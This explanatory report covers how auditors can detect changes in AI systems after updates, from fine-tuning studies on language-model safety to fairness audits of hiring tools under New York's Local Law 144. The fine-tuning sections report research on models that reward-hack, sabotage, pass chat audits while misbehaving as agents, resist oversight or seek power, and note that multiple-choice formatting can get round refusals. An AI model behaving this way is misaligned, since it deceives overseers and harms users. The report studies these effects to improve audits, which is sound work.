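The seed can matter more than a deliberate design change. Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compresses audio. The seed explained 85.3 per cent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, while compression explained 8.3 per cent. For gender and age, however, compression explained far more than the seed did. The seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons when the model was trained on 460 hours of recordings, but in only 6 when it was trained on 960 hours of more varied recordings. The researchers studied one family of models and had six runs to estimate the spread, so these percentages may not apply to a hiring tool. Their results still show that accuracy on familiar data is a poor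 test of whether two training runs treat groups alike.

### Fine-tuning and unrelated requests

Fine-tuning trains a model on a new problem, unlike retraining from a new seed, which produces a different answer to the same one. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data could weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. In work first released in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as educational material, so the code alone does not explain the change.

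Jerry Kaplan, an adjunct lecturer at Stanford University, reviews these results and a case from 2025 in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In the 2025 case, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. After further safety training on chat questions, the model behaved well in chat tests, so an auditor who asked only chat questions would have passed it, even though it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

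An audit can also miss a change in behaviour if it covers only one language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English with the help of an AI model and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each language, using three seeds, and then sent them 440 harmful requests. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before. In English, the same model generally complied less after fine-tuning in another language, so an auditor who tested only in English could have recorded an improvement.

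The smallest models show how much the result depends on the combination of model and language. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests with which each model complied, before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Fine-tuned in | Tested in English | Tested in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
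| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

After Hindi training, the Llama model complied with more harmful requests in English and fewer in Hindi. The Qwen model complied with fewer in every case, but it may not have become safer, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had damaged it. Scores on a general knowledge test did not reliably indicate these changes, because a model's compliance could rise whether its score rose, fell or stayed the same.

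### Kaplan's experiment with harmful medical advice

The experiments so far mostly compare a model before and after one kind of fine-tuning. Kaplan instead increased the share of harmful training data in steps to see how much was needed before a behavioural test detected a change. He used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Llama answers directly.

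Each training set contained answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. One set had only correct answers, another had only subtly harmful ones, and the rest mixed the two. Kaplan compared each model with the one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Even training on only correct medical advice reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with its reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these two comparisons, but they agree with earlier results from Qi and colleagues.

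The test questions covered three types of behaviour:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- **Acceptance of oversight:** whether it accepts being stopped or modified (30 questions, each in six wordings).
- **Harmful requests:** whether it refuses them (35 questions, each in one wording).

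Another language model classified the answers. Kaplan ran a null test to find out how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Every version of a model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers was noise. For self-interest, the share of good answers typically differed by about 3 points between the two sets. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance at the 5 per cent level. It was significant for one version on oversight and for none on harmful requests. If the test had found significant differences in, say, ten of the 40, it would have been unfit to detect real changes.

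The table shows the percentage-point change in good answers on self-interest, compared with the model trained only on correct advice. Kaplan trained Llama for fewer steps.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

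Qwen's answers barely changed with reasoning on until 90 per cent of the training data was harmful, but the same weights gave steadily worse answers with reasoning off as the harmful share rose. Medical advice followed the same pattern. When 75 per cent of the training data was harmful, Qwen gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier recognised only 77 per cent of answers known to be harmful.

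The model's internal activity also changed steadily. Kaplan used published software to measure how far it moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. At a harmful share of 75 per cent, it moved 71 per cent as far as it did at 100 per cent. This measure is a poor warning sign by itself, because training on correct advice caused a shift about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content, without making the model's answers on self-interest any worse.

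Even a short stretch of reasoning improved the answers. In a separate run at a harmful share of 75 per cent, good answers fell by 21 points without reasoning and by 5 points after just 256 tokens of it, although the software often cut the model off mid-thought. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence, good answers fell by about 15 points, compared with 23 points without any reasoning in the same run. This difference was mostly within the noise.

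Kaplan found that in fewer than 2 per cent of replies the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then gave a good one for show. He thinks a more likely explanation is that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it does not reason first. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to take effect. He did not test either explanation by training on examples that include reasoning.

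Auditors are therefore assessing the model together with its reasoning setting. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a customer could legitimately run the model in the one configuration where it would fail the test.

A single overall score would have made the change harder to see. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven types of behaviour with Qwen's reasoning on. After training on entirely harmful advice, the overall share of good answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline. If the other five types had not changed and each type counted equally, the overall score would have fallen by only (18 + 16)/7, or about 5 points, which the run was too small to detect reliably. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two types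 that had moved, to avoid testing the finding on the questions that had suggested it. On the new questions, the effect on self-interest was smaller, at 12 points, but clear.

The experiment covers two small models and has only one run for most training sets. The exact point at which Qwen's answers change with reasoning on is therefore uncertain, though separate runs at 90, 95 and 99 per cent all showed a drop. Training on risky financial advice produced a drop of 41 points for Llama but only 6 for Qwen with reasoning on, and the 6-point drop was indistinguishable from noise when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position. Nobody has shown whether reasoning masks such a change as thoroughly in larger models or after ordinary updates by providers.

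### Models that resist

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. Training on insecure code had relatively little effect on the Qwen 2.5 models that Betley and colleagues tested. Dickson later trained nine open models on such code and found misbehaviour in only 0.68 per cent of answers, compared with 0.07 per cent before training. But a model that is resistant to one kind of data may still be affected by another. Nghiem and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice did make a Qwen 2.5 model misbehave.

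Published models provide a more practical test than data sets designed to cause trouble. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that model and found an average safety loss of 4.9 points. One of the eight was the raw model from before Meta's instruction training, which nobody would expect to refuse reliably. Among the other seven, the average loss was 3.1 points and the median was 2.0, though one model lost 14.2 points and another was 6.2 points safer than the original. Relatives of a Qwen model showed no average loss of safety.

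These small averages are only partly reassuring. The sample included a Llama version whose makers had tried to remove its refusals, and its safety score was only 1.9 points lower than the original's. Either the removal did not work well or the score is not very sensitive to it. Han and Takahashi also chose models with good public documentation, so their sample may underrepresent careless fine-tuning.

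### When the judge is wrong

Most of these studies rely on automated judges, which can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and had Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, judge their answers to 1,840 harmful prompts (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Llama Guard flagged 27.0 per cent of Qwen3-4B's answers before fine-tuning, 8.5 per cent after fine-tuning on school mathematics, and 48.7 per cent after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions.

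The increase was at least partly an artefact. The model had learned to answer with a single letter, and did so even when asked for dangerous instructions. A reply of "C" doesn't help anyone cause harm, but Llama Guard labelled many such replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are coherent before interpreting a safety score. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the new task, because other researchers have found that a multiple-choice format can get around a model's refusals.

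The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. For a smaller Llama model, the share of harmful answers fell during training while the share of requests it complied with rose. These two results can both be correct because a model can respond to a dangerous request with general information or a warning instead of refusing.

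Someone has to read the answers to find out how much of a measured decline is real. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. Their automated judge flagged 5.2 per cent of the Korean answers to harmful prompts before training and 17.9 per cent afterwards, while the English rate did not detectably change. The Korean rate rose by a similar amount even when the researchers removed all Korean examples from the training data.

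Four people then read Korean answers without knowing which version of the model had produced them. One, from the study's own team, found no statistically significant increase. The other three, native speakers from outside the team, found increases of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. The automated judge had reported 14.1 points for the same training run, so the three outside readers confirmed about 40 to 75 per cent of the measured loss. After retraining, the judge also flagged 5.5 points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, which suggests that it was reacting partly to a change in style.

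This complicates Kaplan's argument that an imperfect judge does little damage in a before-and-after comparison, because its errors cancel out if it makes the same ones on both versions. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that when their first reader considered an answer safe, the judge was less likely to agree if the answer came from the fine-tuned model. Such errors don't cancel out, and a null test can't reveal them because it compares a model with itself, so the style stays the same.

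Kaplan's main result is less vulnerable to this problem. His comparison model had also learned to answer medical questions in a similar format, and a second judge using a seven-point scale found the same pattern. The 30-point drop with reasoning off is also much larger than the judge's error on harmless Korean prompts. An auditor who uses one automated judge and finds a rise of only a few points after fine-tuning should have people read a sample of answers from both versions before reporting that the model became less safe.

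## Testing whether an update made a measured harm better or worse

A vendor that retrains its hiring tool may report a smaller gap between groups than in last year's audit. The two audits can't show that the retraining helped, because the applicants have changed as well as the model. A changing population can affect such a gap even when the model stays the same. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery. They then followed the unaltered models through 2023 on almost 1.6 million further operations. The accuracy gap between women and men grew for all three.

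The researchers also kept a second copy of each model and updated it whenever its predictions got worse. By the end, these updates had returned the gap to about its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for mortality and made no detectable difference for pneumonia. Running both copies on the same patients let the researchers separate the effect of updating from that of a changing population.

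### Running both versions on the same cases

In a paired comparison, the old and new models score the same people, so differences between people can't explain a difference in the results. The cases have to be fresh, meaning nobody has used them to train either model or to decide whether to update. Otherwise the new model could look better because it had already learned from those cases. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) examines how reliable paired comparisons are when an auditor looks back over several periods of updates.

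Ceross and Zhu compare error rates. The true-positive rate is the share of people with the relevant outcome whom the model correctly identifies. If 200 applicants are qualified and a hiring tool advances 150 of them, its true-positive rate is 75 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool advances. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the tool's decisions alone, but these two rates also require labels marking each applicant as qualified or unqualified. Employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so these labels are scarce.

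For each period, the auditor calculates the gap between two groups under each model, ignores which group did better, and subtracts the old model's gap from the new one's. The average over all periods is

D = (100/T) × Σ (|g_new(t)| − |g_old(t)|)

where T is the number of periods, g_new(t) is the difference between the groups' true-positive rates under the new model in period t, and g_old(t) is the same difference under the old model. The factor of 100 converts the result to percentage points. Suppose the old model's gaps were 8 and 6 points in two periods and the new model's were 5 and 7. Then D is (−3 + 1)/2, or −1 point. The gap shrank on average, although it had grown by the second period.

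Testing both models on the same cases usually makes the estimate more precise as well, because chance affects both models in similar ways. In one of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, correlation between the models' predictions cut the variance of the estimate by about half when the same group did worse under both models, but raised it by about half when the update reversed which group did worse.

### Why small samples distort the change

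Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common measures of disparity are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Suppose a model treats two groups identically, but one audit finds a gap of +3 points and the next finds a gap of −3. These average to zero, but if the auditors report only the size of each gap, the average is 3.

Subtracting one inflated gap from another removes the error only if both are inflated equally. In Ceross and Zhu's example, the old model has a true-positive rate of 50 per cent in both groups. The new model has rates of 50 and 55 per cent, so the true change is an increase of 5 points. Each period's audit includes 500 people with the relevant outcome from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger one. The standard error of the old model's gap is

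√(0.25/500 + 0.25/2,000) = 0.025

or 2.5 points. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard errors, so the old model will appear to have a gap of about 2 points when it has none. The new model's gap of 5 points is far enough from zero that chance rarely reverses its sign, and its average estimate is only 0.04 points too high. The auditor therefore subtracts too much and reports an average increase of 3.05 points instead of 5.

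The error is larger in smaller samples:

| People with the outcome per period, smaller group | Larger group | Average estimate of a true 5-point increase |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.67 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 3.05 |

Averaging over ten periods instead of one reduces the spread of the estimates to 31.6 per cent of its former size, but they still centre on 3.05 when the true value is 5, so the auditor becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. In 2,000 simulated audits of this example, a standard 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 12 per cent of the time. Yet 58 per cent of the audits correctly reported an increase and none reported a decrease, so an audit can correctly identify the direction of a change but misestimate its size.

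An auditor who knows beforehand which group does worse can avoid this bias by keeping each gap's sign. In the example, the signed difference between the two gaps would average exactly 5 points. But if an update turned a 5-point disadvantage for women into a 5-point disadvantage for men, the signed difference would be 10 points even though the size of the gap had not changed.

### The same data with two different intervals

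To allow for chance, Ceross and Zhu put an interval around each estimate and compare it with a margin of half a percentage point. The audit reports a reduction if the whole interval lies below −0.5, an increase if it all lies above +0.5, and no change larger than the margin if it all lies between the two. Any other result is inconclusive.

The intervals for D come from a bootstrap and are calculated in two standard ways. A computer draws cases at random from the audit's data, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the original size, and then recalculates D. It repeats this 10,000 times. The percentile interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. The basic interval is the mirror image of the percentile interval around the original estimate, so the two always have the same width. If the percentile interval extends 1.3 points below the estimate and 3.5 above it, the basic interval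 extends 3.5 below and 1.3 above.

Ceross and Zhu simulated 20 histories of a model that its developer updated on a fixed schedule, and audited each history 100 times. Every audit covered ten periods with 1,250 people in each. Because they knew the true change in each history, they could check every conclusion about the true-positive rate. They also tried a variant of the basic interval that draws smaller samples and rescales the results.

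| Result in 2,000 audits | Percentile | Basic | Basic, smaller samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% | 78.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 | 508 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 | 64 |
| False reports of a reduction | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 | 1,428 |
| Wrong share of all conclusions | 3.7% | 10.3% | 11.2% |

Switching from percentile to basic intervals produced almost five times as many correct conclusions and 14 times as many wrong ones. The data and estimates were identical, so the extra conclusions came only from moving the intervals, which put more of them entirely beyond the margin, sometimes on the wrong side. In one audit, the gap had actually grown by 2.1 points, but the estimated change was −1.9. The percentile interval ran from −3.2 to +1.6, which is inconclusive. The basic interval ran from −5.4 to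 −0.6, so the audit reported an improvement. The upper end of that interval was so close to the margin that a rerun with five million draws could not settle the verdict.

A reader who sees only the conclusive audits can also encounter wrong conclusions more often than "95 per cent" suggests. If an interval contains the true change in 95 per cent of audits, at most 5 per cent of all audits will reach a wrong conclusion, but that limit doesn't apply to the conclusive audits alone. With the smaller-sample intervals, wrong conclusions made up 3.2 per cent of all audits and 11.2 per cent of the conclusive ones.

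The percentile interval isn't always the better choice. It left 96 per cent of these audits inconclusive, and Ceross and Zhu selected this group of histories after seeing earlier results. Across a wider set of 299 comparisons of true-positive rates, basic intervals contained the true change less often than percentile intervals did in 229 and more often in 19. All the simulated models were logistic regressions, a simple type of model. More data helped more clearly than a different interval. With 20,000 people per period, percentile intervals gave correct conclusions in 56.6 per cent of audits and wrong ones in 0.1 per cent. Auditors should fix their choice of interval in advance, along with the criteria.

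### When a gap shrinks because one group is worse off

An audit may correctly find a smaller gap between groups after an update that helped nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and illustrate it with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose it identifies 85 per cent of future cancers in white patients and 75 per cent in Black patients. If an update lowers the figure for white patients to 76 per cent and leaves the figure for Black patients unchanged, the gap falls from 10 points to 1, but only because the system misses nine more of every 100 cancers in white patients.

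Developers can cause this without intending to. When they set software to equalise a rate between groups while losing as little accuracy as possible, it often raises the rate for one group and lowers it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap by lowering the average true-positive rate of every group.

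The surgery study shows that the opposite can happen too. The original pneumonia model's risk estimates became less accurate for men over the years and stayed about the same for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model improved the estimates for men more than for women, which left a larger gap than in the original model. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have advised the hospitals to keep the original model, even though it was less accurate.

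Ceross and Zhu used US census records to compare models that predict whether someone is employed. When they counted every record equally, scheduled updates reduced the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points on average, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap grew by 0.53 points, even though the models' predictions were the same. They did not calculate intervals for these figures, but the reversal shows why auditors have to state which population their results describe.

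Ceross and Zhu want audit reports to give each group's true-positive and false-positive rates before and after an update. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, fairness reports usually reduce these rates to a single gap between groups, which makes it impossible to see whether the update helped one group or harmed the other.

### Checking repeatedly without more false alarms

Ceross and Zhu's intervals assume that the auditor decided in advance how many cases to collect. Many auditors would rather check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is clear. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking the p-value from an ordinary significance test will eventually get a significant result, even if the system is fair.

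Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that permits any number of looks. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the system favours one group. In each round, the auditor draws one person from each group and updates the stake:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (Y_A − Y_B)]

Y_A is 1 if the system advances the person from group A and 0 if it doesn't, and Y_B is the same for group B. The number λ sets the size and direction of the bet. With λ = 0.5, the stake grows by half if the system advances only the person from group A, halves if it advances only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

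If the system advances both groups at the same rate, the bet neither gains nor loses on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm can therefore stop and report a disparity as soon as that happens. Eight wins in a row at λ = 0.5 would be enough, since 1.5^8 is about 25.6. To compare true-positive rates, the auditor draws only people who have the relevant outcome.

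Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. Auditors who repeated a conventional test on each new batch of cases would have had far more false alarms than they intended. Making the conventional test stricter each time mostly fixed this, but the stricter test usually took longer than the betting method to detect real disparities.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

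- The auditor must set each bet before seeing the result.
- The system's outputs must have known limits, such as 0 and 1.
- The cases must be a random sample of each group, or the auditor must know how likely each person was to be included, at least within limits.

The last condition rules out searching for failures. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out that when an auditor deliberately seeks out difficult cases, the results can't be used to estimate a group's average performance.

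The basic test detects any difference, which may be stricter than an auditor wants. To allow a tolerance, the auditor splits the stake between two games, one for each direction, and counts only differences beyond the tolerance. The number of cases needed then grows roughly with 1/(gap − tolerance)². If the tolerance is 5 points, confirming a violation takes about 25 times as many cases when the true gap is 6 points as when it is 10. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same difficulty with a different sequential test. The cases often ran out before the test reached a verdict on systems close to the limit, and comparing true-positive rates took more cases than comparing selection rates. They don't claim an exact limit on false alarms for their stopping rule.

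A betting-based audit can continue while a company updates its model, but it may miss a disparity that appears only briefly. An alarm shows only that a disparity exists, and the disparity may have existed before the update, so the auditor still needs the old model for comparison.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting to test whether an update helped. Each test question counts as +1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Questions on which both versions give the same answer therefore count as 0 without anyone checking them. An automated judge helps choose which of the remaining questions people should label, and the test ends when it can classify the update as better, worse or within the tolerance. The method limits the risk of a wrong verdict no matter when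 the developer stops. However, it measures overall accuracy, which an update can raise while making the model less accurate for a small group.

That saving in labels applies only partly to gaps between groups. Cases on which the two models agree cancel out when an auditor calculates how much one group's rate has changed. But to find the size of each model's gap, the auditor also needs to know how many people in each group both models got right.

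### What the auditor needs

The old model has to remain available, along with its input-preparation steps and the cutoff score for a positive decision. Customers who rent a model can't ensure this. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models as essay graders, a provider restricted the researchers' access to one of the models they were testing. If a language model also supplies the labels, the auditor has to keep that model fixed too. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, essay scores fell by 133 points, about two-thirds of a grade step on each of the five skills assessed.

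The fresh cases should come from the people the system currently serves, and the auditor has to withhold those cases from the developers until all the updates under review are complete. The auditor must also set the margin before seeing any results. Ceross and Zhu use half a point only as an illustration. A suitable margin depends on how much an error harms the people affected, and a half-point rise in missed cancers may matter more than the same rise in missed job interviews.

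Finding enough cases in the smallest group is often the hardest requirement to meet. An audit of true-positive rates uses only people with the relevant outcome. If a group makes up 10 per cent of applicants and 40 per cent of its members are qualified, the auditor needs 12,500 applicants per period to find 500 qualified people from that group. Even with 500, the error in Ceross and Zhu's example was about 2 percentage points. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, reducing it to half a point would take 16 times as many people, or 8,000 from the smaller group and 32,000 from the larger one.

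Few organisations have that much labelled data for every group. Davis and colleagues had records of 1.7 million operations, but their comparison by race covered only Black and white patients because the other groups were too small. The records from 2014 to 2023 included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients, or about 290 per quarter. At the overall death rate of 1 per cent, each quarter's true-positive rate would be based on about three deaths. For a group that small, the auditor should report that the data can't show whether the update helped or harmed, because readers may otherwise take an inconclusive result as evidence that nothing changed.

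## How a fixed criterion turns a harm into a number

An auditor can test the right version of a tool on plenty of cases and still miss the harm that prompted the audit. Nobody can measure unfair hiring directly, for example, so someone has to choose a quantity to stand in for it, the groups to compare, the data to use and perhaps a threshold, and each choice leaves something out.

New York City's Local Law 144 is a well-documented example. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses to the law, it was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It passed in 2021, took effect in July 2023, and covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the audit calculations in its *Notice of Adoption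 of Final Rule* (2023).

### From a worry to a measure

The worry behind the law is that a tool will keep people from getting jobs because of their race or sex. A clear case would be a tool that rejects a qualified woman but would have advanced an equally qualified man. The tool's decisions alone don't reveal such cases, because they don't show who was qualified.

The city's rule therefore uses the impact ratio, which leaves qualifications out. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that the question to ask of any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. The impact ratio doesn't show this. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, even though its choices would have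 nothing to do with the job.

When a tool gives each applicant a score and leaves the cut-off to the employer, the rule replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 audits published under the law, objects that employers set their own cut-offs, and there may be none that uses the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, 2 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men advance, a ratio of 0.11.

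A criterion that covers only one outcome can also miss a harm that moves to another outcome. In one of the successor models that Facchini tested, the elite premium moved from the amount invested to the decision whether to invest.

### Whom the audit counts

The rule requires separate comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. With the federal categories it adopts, a full audit reports 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 impact ratios.

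Age, disability and pregnancy are not among the categories. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues that links this narrow focus to industry lobbying. According to *Null Compliance*, the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected all older applicants. Such a system could still have a ratio of 1.00 in all 23 comparisons.

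Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but they must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. One of DCWP's worked examples shows why this exception exists. Of 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects 7 of them. Their impact ratio is 0.789, the only one in the example below four-fifths. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

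A ratio that depends so much on one person is weak evidence, but the rule sets its limit as a share of the data rather than a number of people. In an audit as large as Phenom's, which covered 12.5 million applications, an auditor could leave out a group with almost 250,000 of them, enough to estimate its ratio very precisely. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, this exception removed 20 per cent of the impact ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

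Applicants who don't state their race or sex drop out of the calculation too. The rule requires auditors to report how many there are, and 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected included such applicants. To see how much the missing answers could matter, the researchers assumed that all of these applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had rejected every one. Suppose a tool selects half the men and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be women, and another 100 applicants don't state their sex. If those 100 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the impact ratio would fall from 1.00 to 0.50.

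Under this assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such an extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28 per cent of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

### Which decisions the audit pools

An auditor may combine records from different kinds of jobs and from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling produces larger samples, but opposite biases can cancel out. For example, 500 Black and 500 white applicants might apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers for finance jobs. If the tool advanced 60 per cent of the Black applicants and 40 per cent of the white applicants for the warehouse jobs, and the reverse for the finance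 jobs, the pooled impact ratio would be 1.00, even though the less favoured group's ratio would be 0.67 for each kind of job.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this problem in 4 million real applications that more than 3 million people had submitted and one vendor's algorithms had processed. Curry (2026), in *Stanford Study*, identifies the product as Pymetrics, which has applicants play online games, and says the records run from December 2018 to December 2022.

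*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62 per cent of positions. Those positions received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. The corresponding share for Asian applicants was 14.74 per cent. Checking so many positions will produce some false alarms, but the standard it describes also requires statistical significance. At the usual 5 per cent level, chance would on average explain less than half of the affected positions.

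Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that about 40,000 more applications would have moved forward if the tool had advanced the disadvantaged groups in these positions at the rate of the most favoured group. Bana told Dunham that earlier research had reported only averages across all of a vendor's positions. Under US employment law, adverse impact is assessed one position at a time, so a pooled audit can show no adverse impact even when an individual employer is exposed to a claim.

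The rule allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16 per cent of audit reports, and some audits had used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores. Scores generated this way give every group the same expected result, whatever the real tool does.

### A ratio without a pass mark

The rule sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The employer would comply with Local Law 144 by publishing those figures and giving the required notices. Other discrimination laws would still apply, but this one doesn't require anyone to fix the tool or stop using it.

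Readers usually apply the four-fifths rule themselves and must then decide how many of the 23 ratios may fall below 0.8. *Null Compliance* found 9 ratios below 0.8 among 386, or 2.3 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found at least one such ratio in 53 per cent of audits. The first figure is a share of ratios and the second a share of audits, so they are less contradictory than they seem. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, about 42 per cent of audits would contain at least one. A vendor and a critic could therefore truthfully quote very different figures.

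Some auditors add their own verdicts. One declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The customary four-fifths mark may also lose its official source, because the EEOC has proposed rescinding the federal guideline it comes from. Auditors could still calculate the impact ratio the same way, because New York's rule contains its own definition.

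The law bars employers from using a tool if more than a year has passed since its most recent audit. Retraining the tool doesn't change that deadline. A new audit doesn't necessarily use new data. Some of the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. The reports also included no version number or similar detail, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios reflected a change in the tool.

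### How an unfair tool can pass

Suppose every applicant in an invented case states their sex, the data come from one position, and the auditor knows who is qualified:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 40 | 34 |
| Selected and qualified | 40 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 34% |
| Qualified applicants' chance of selection | 80% | 40% |

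The impact ratio is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But a qualified woman is half as likely to advance as a qualified man. The tool rejects 30 qualified women and 10 qualified men. It also advances 14 unqualified women and no unqualified men, which raises the women's selection rate enough to hide the difference.

Those 14 women gain little if the employer interviews everyone the tool selects and turns down all the unqualified applicants. That leaves 40 men and 20 women, so the impact ratio at that stage is 0.50.

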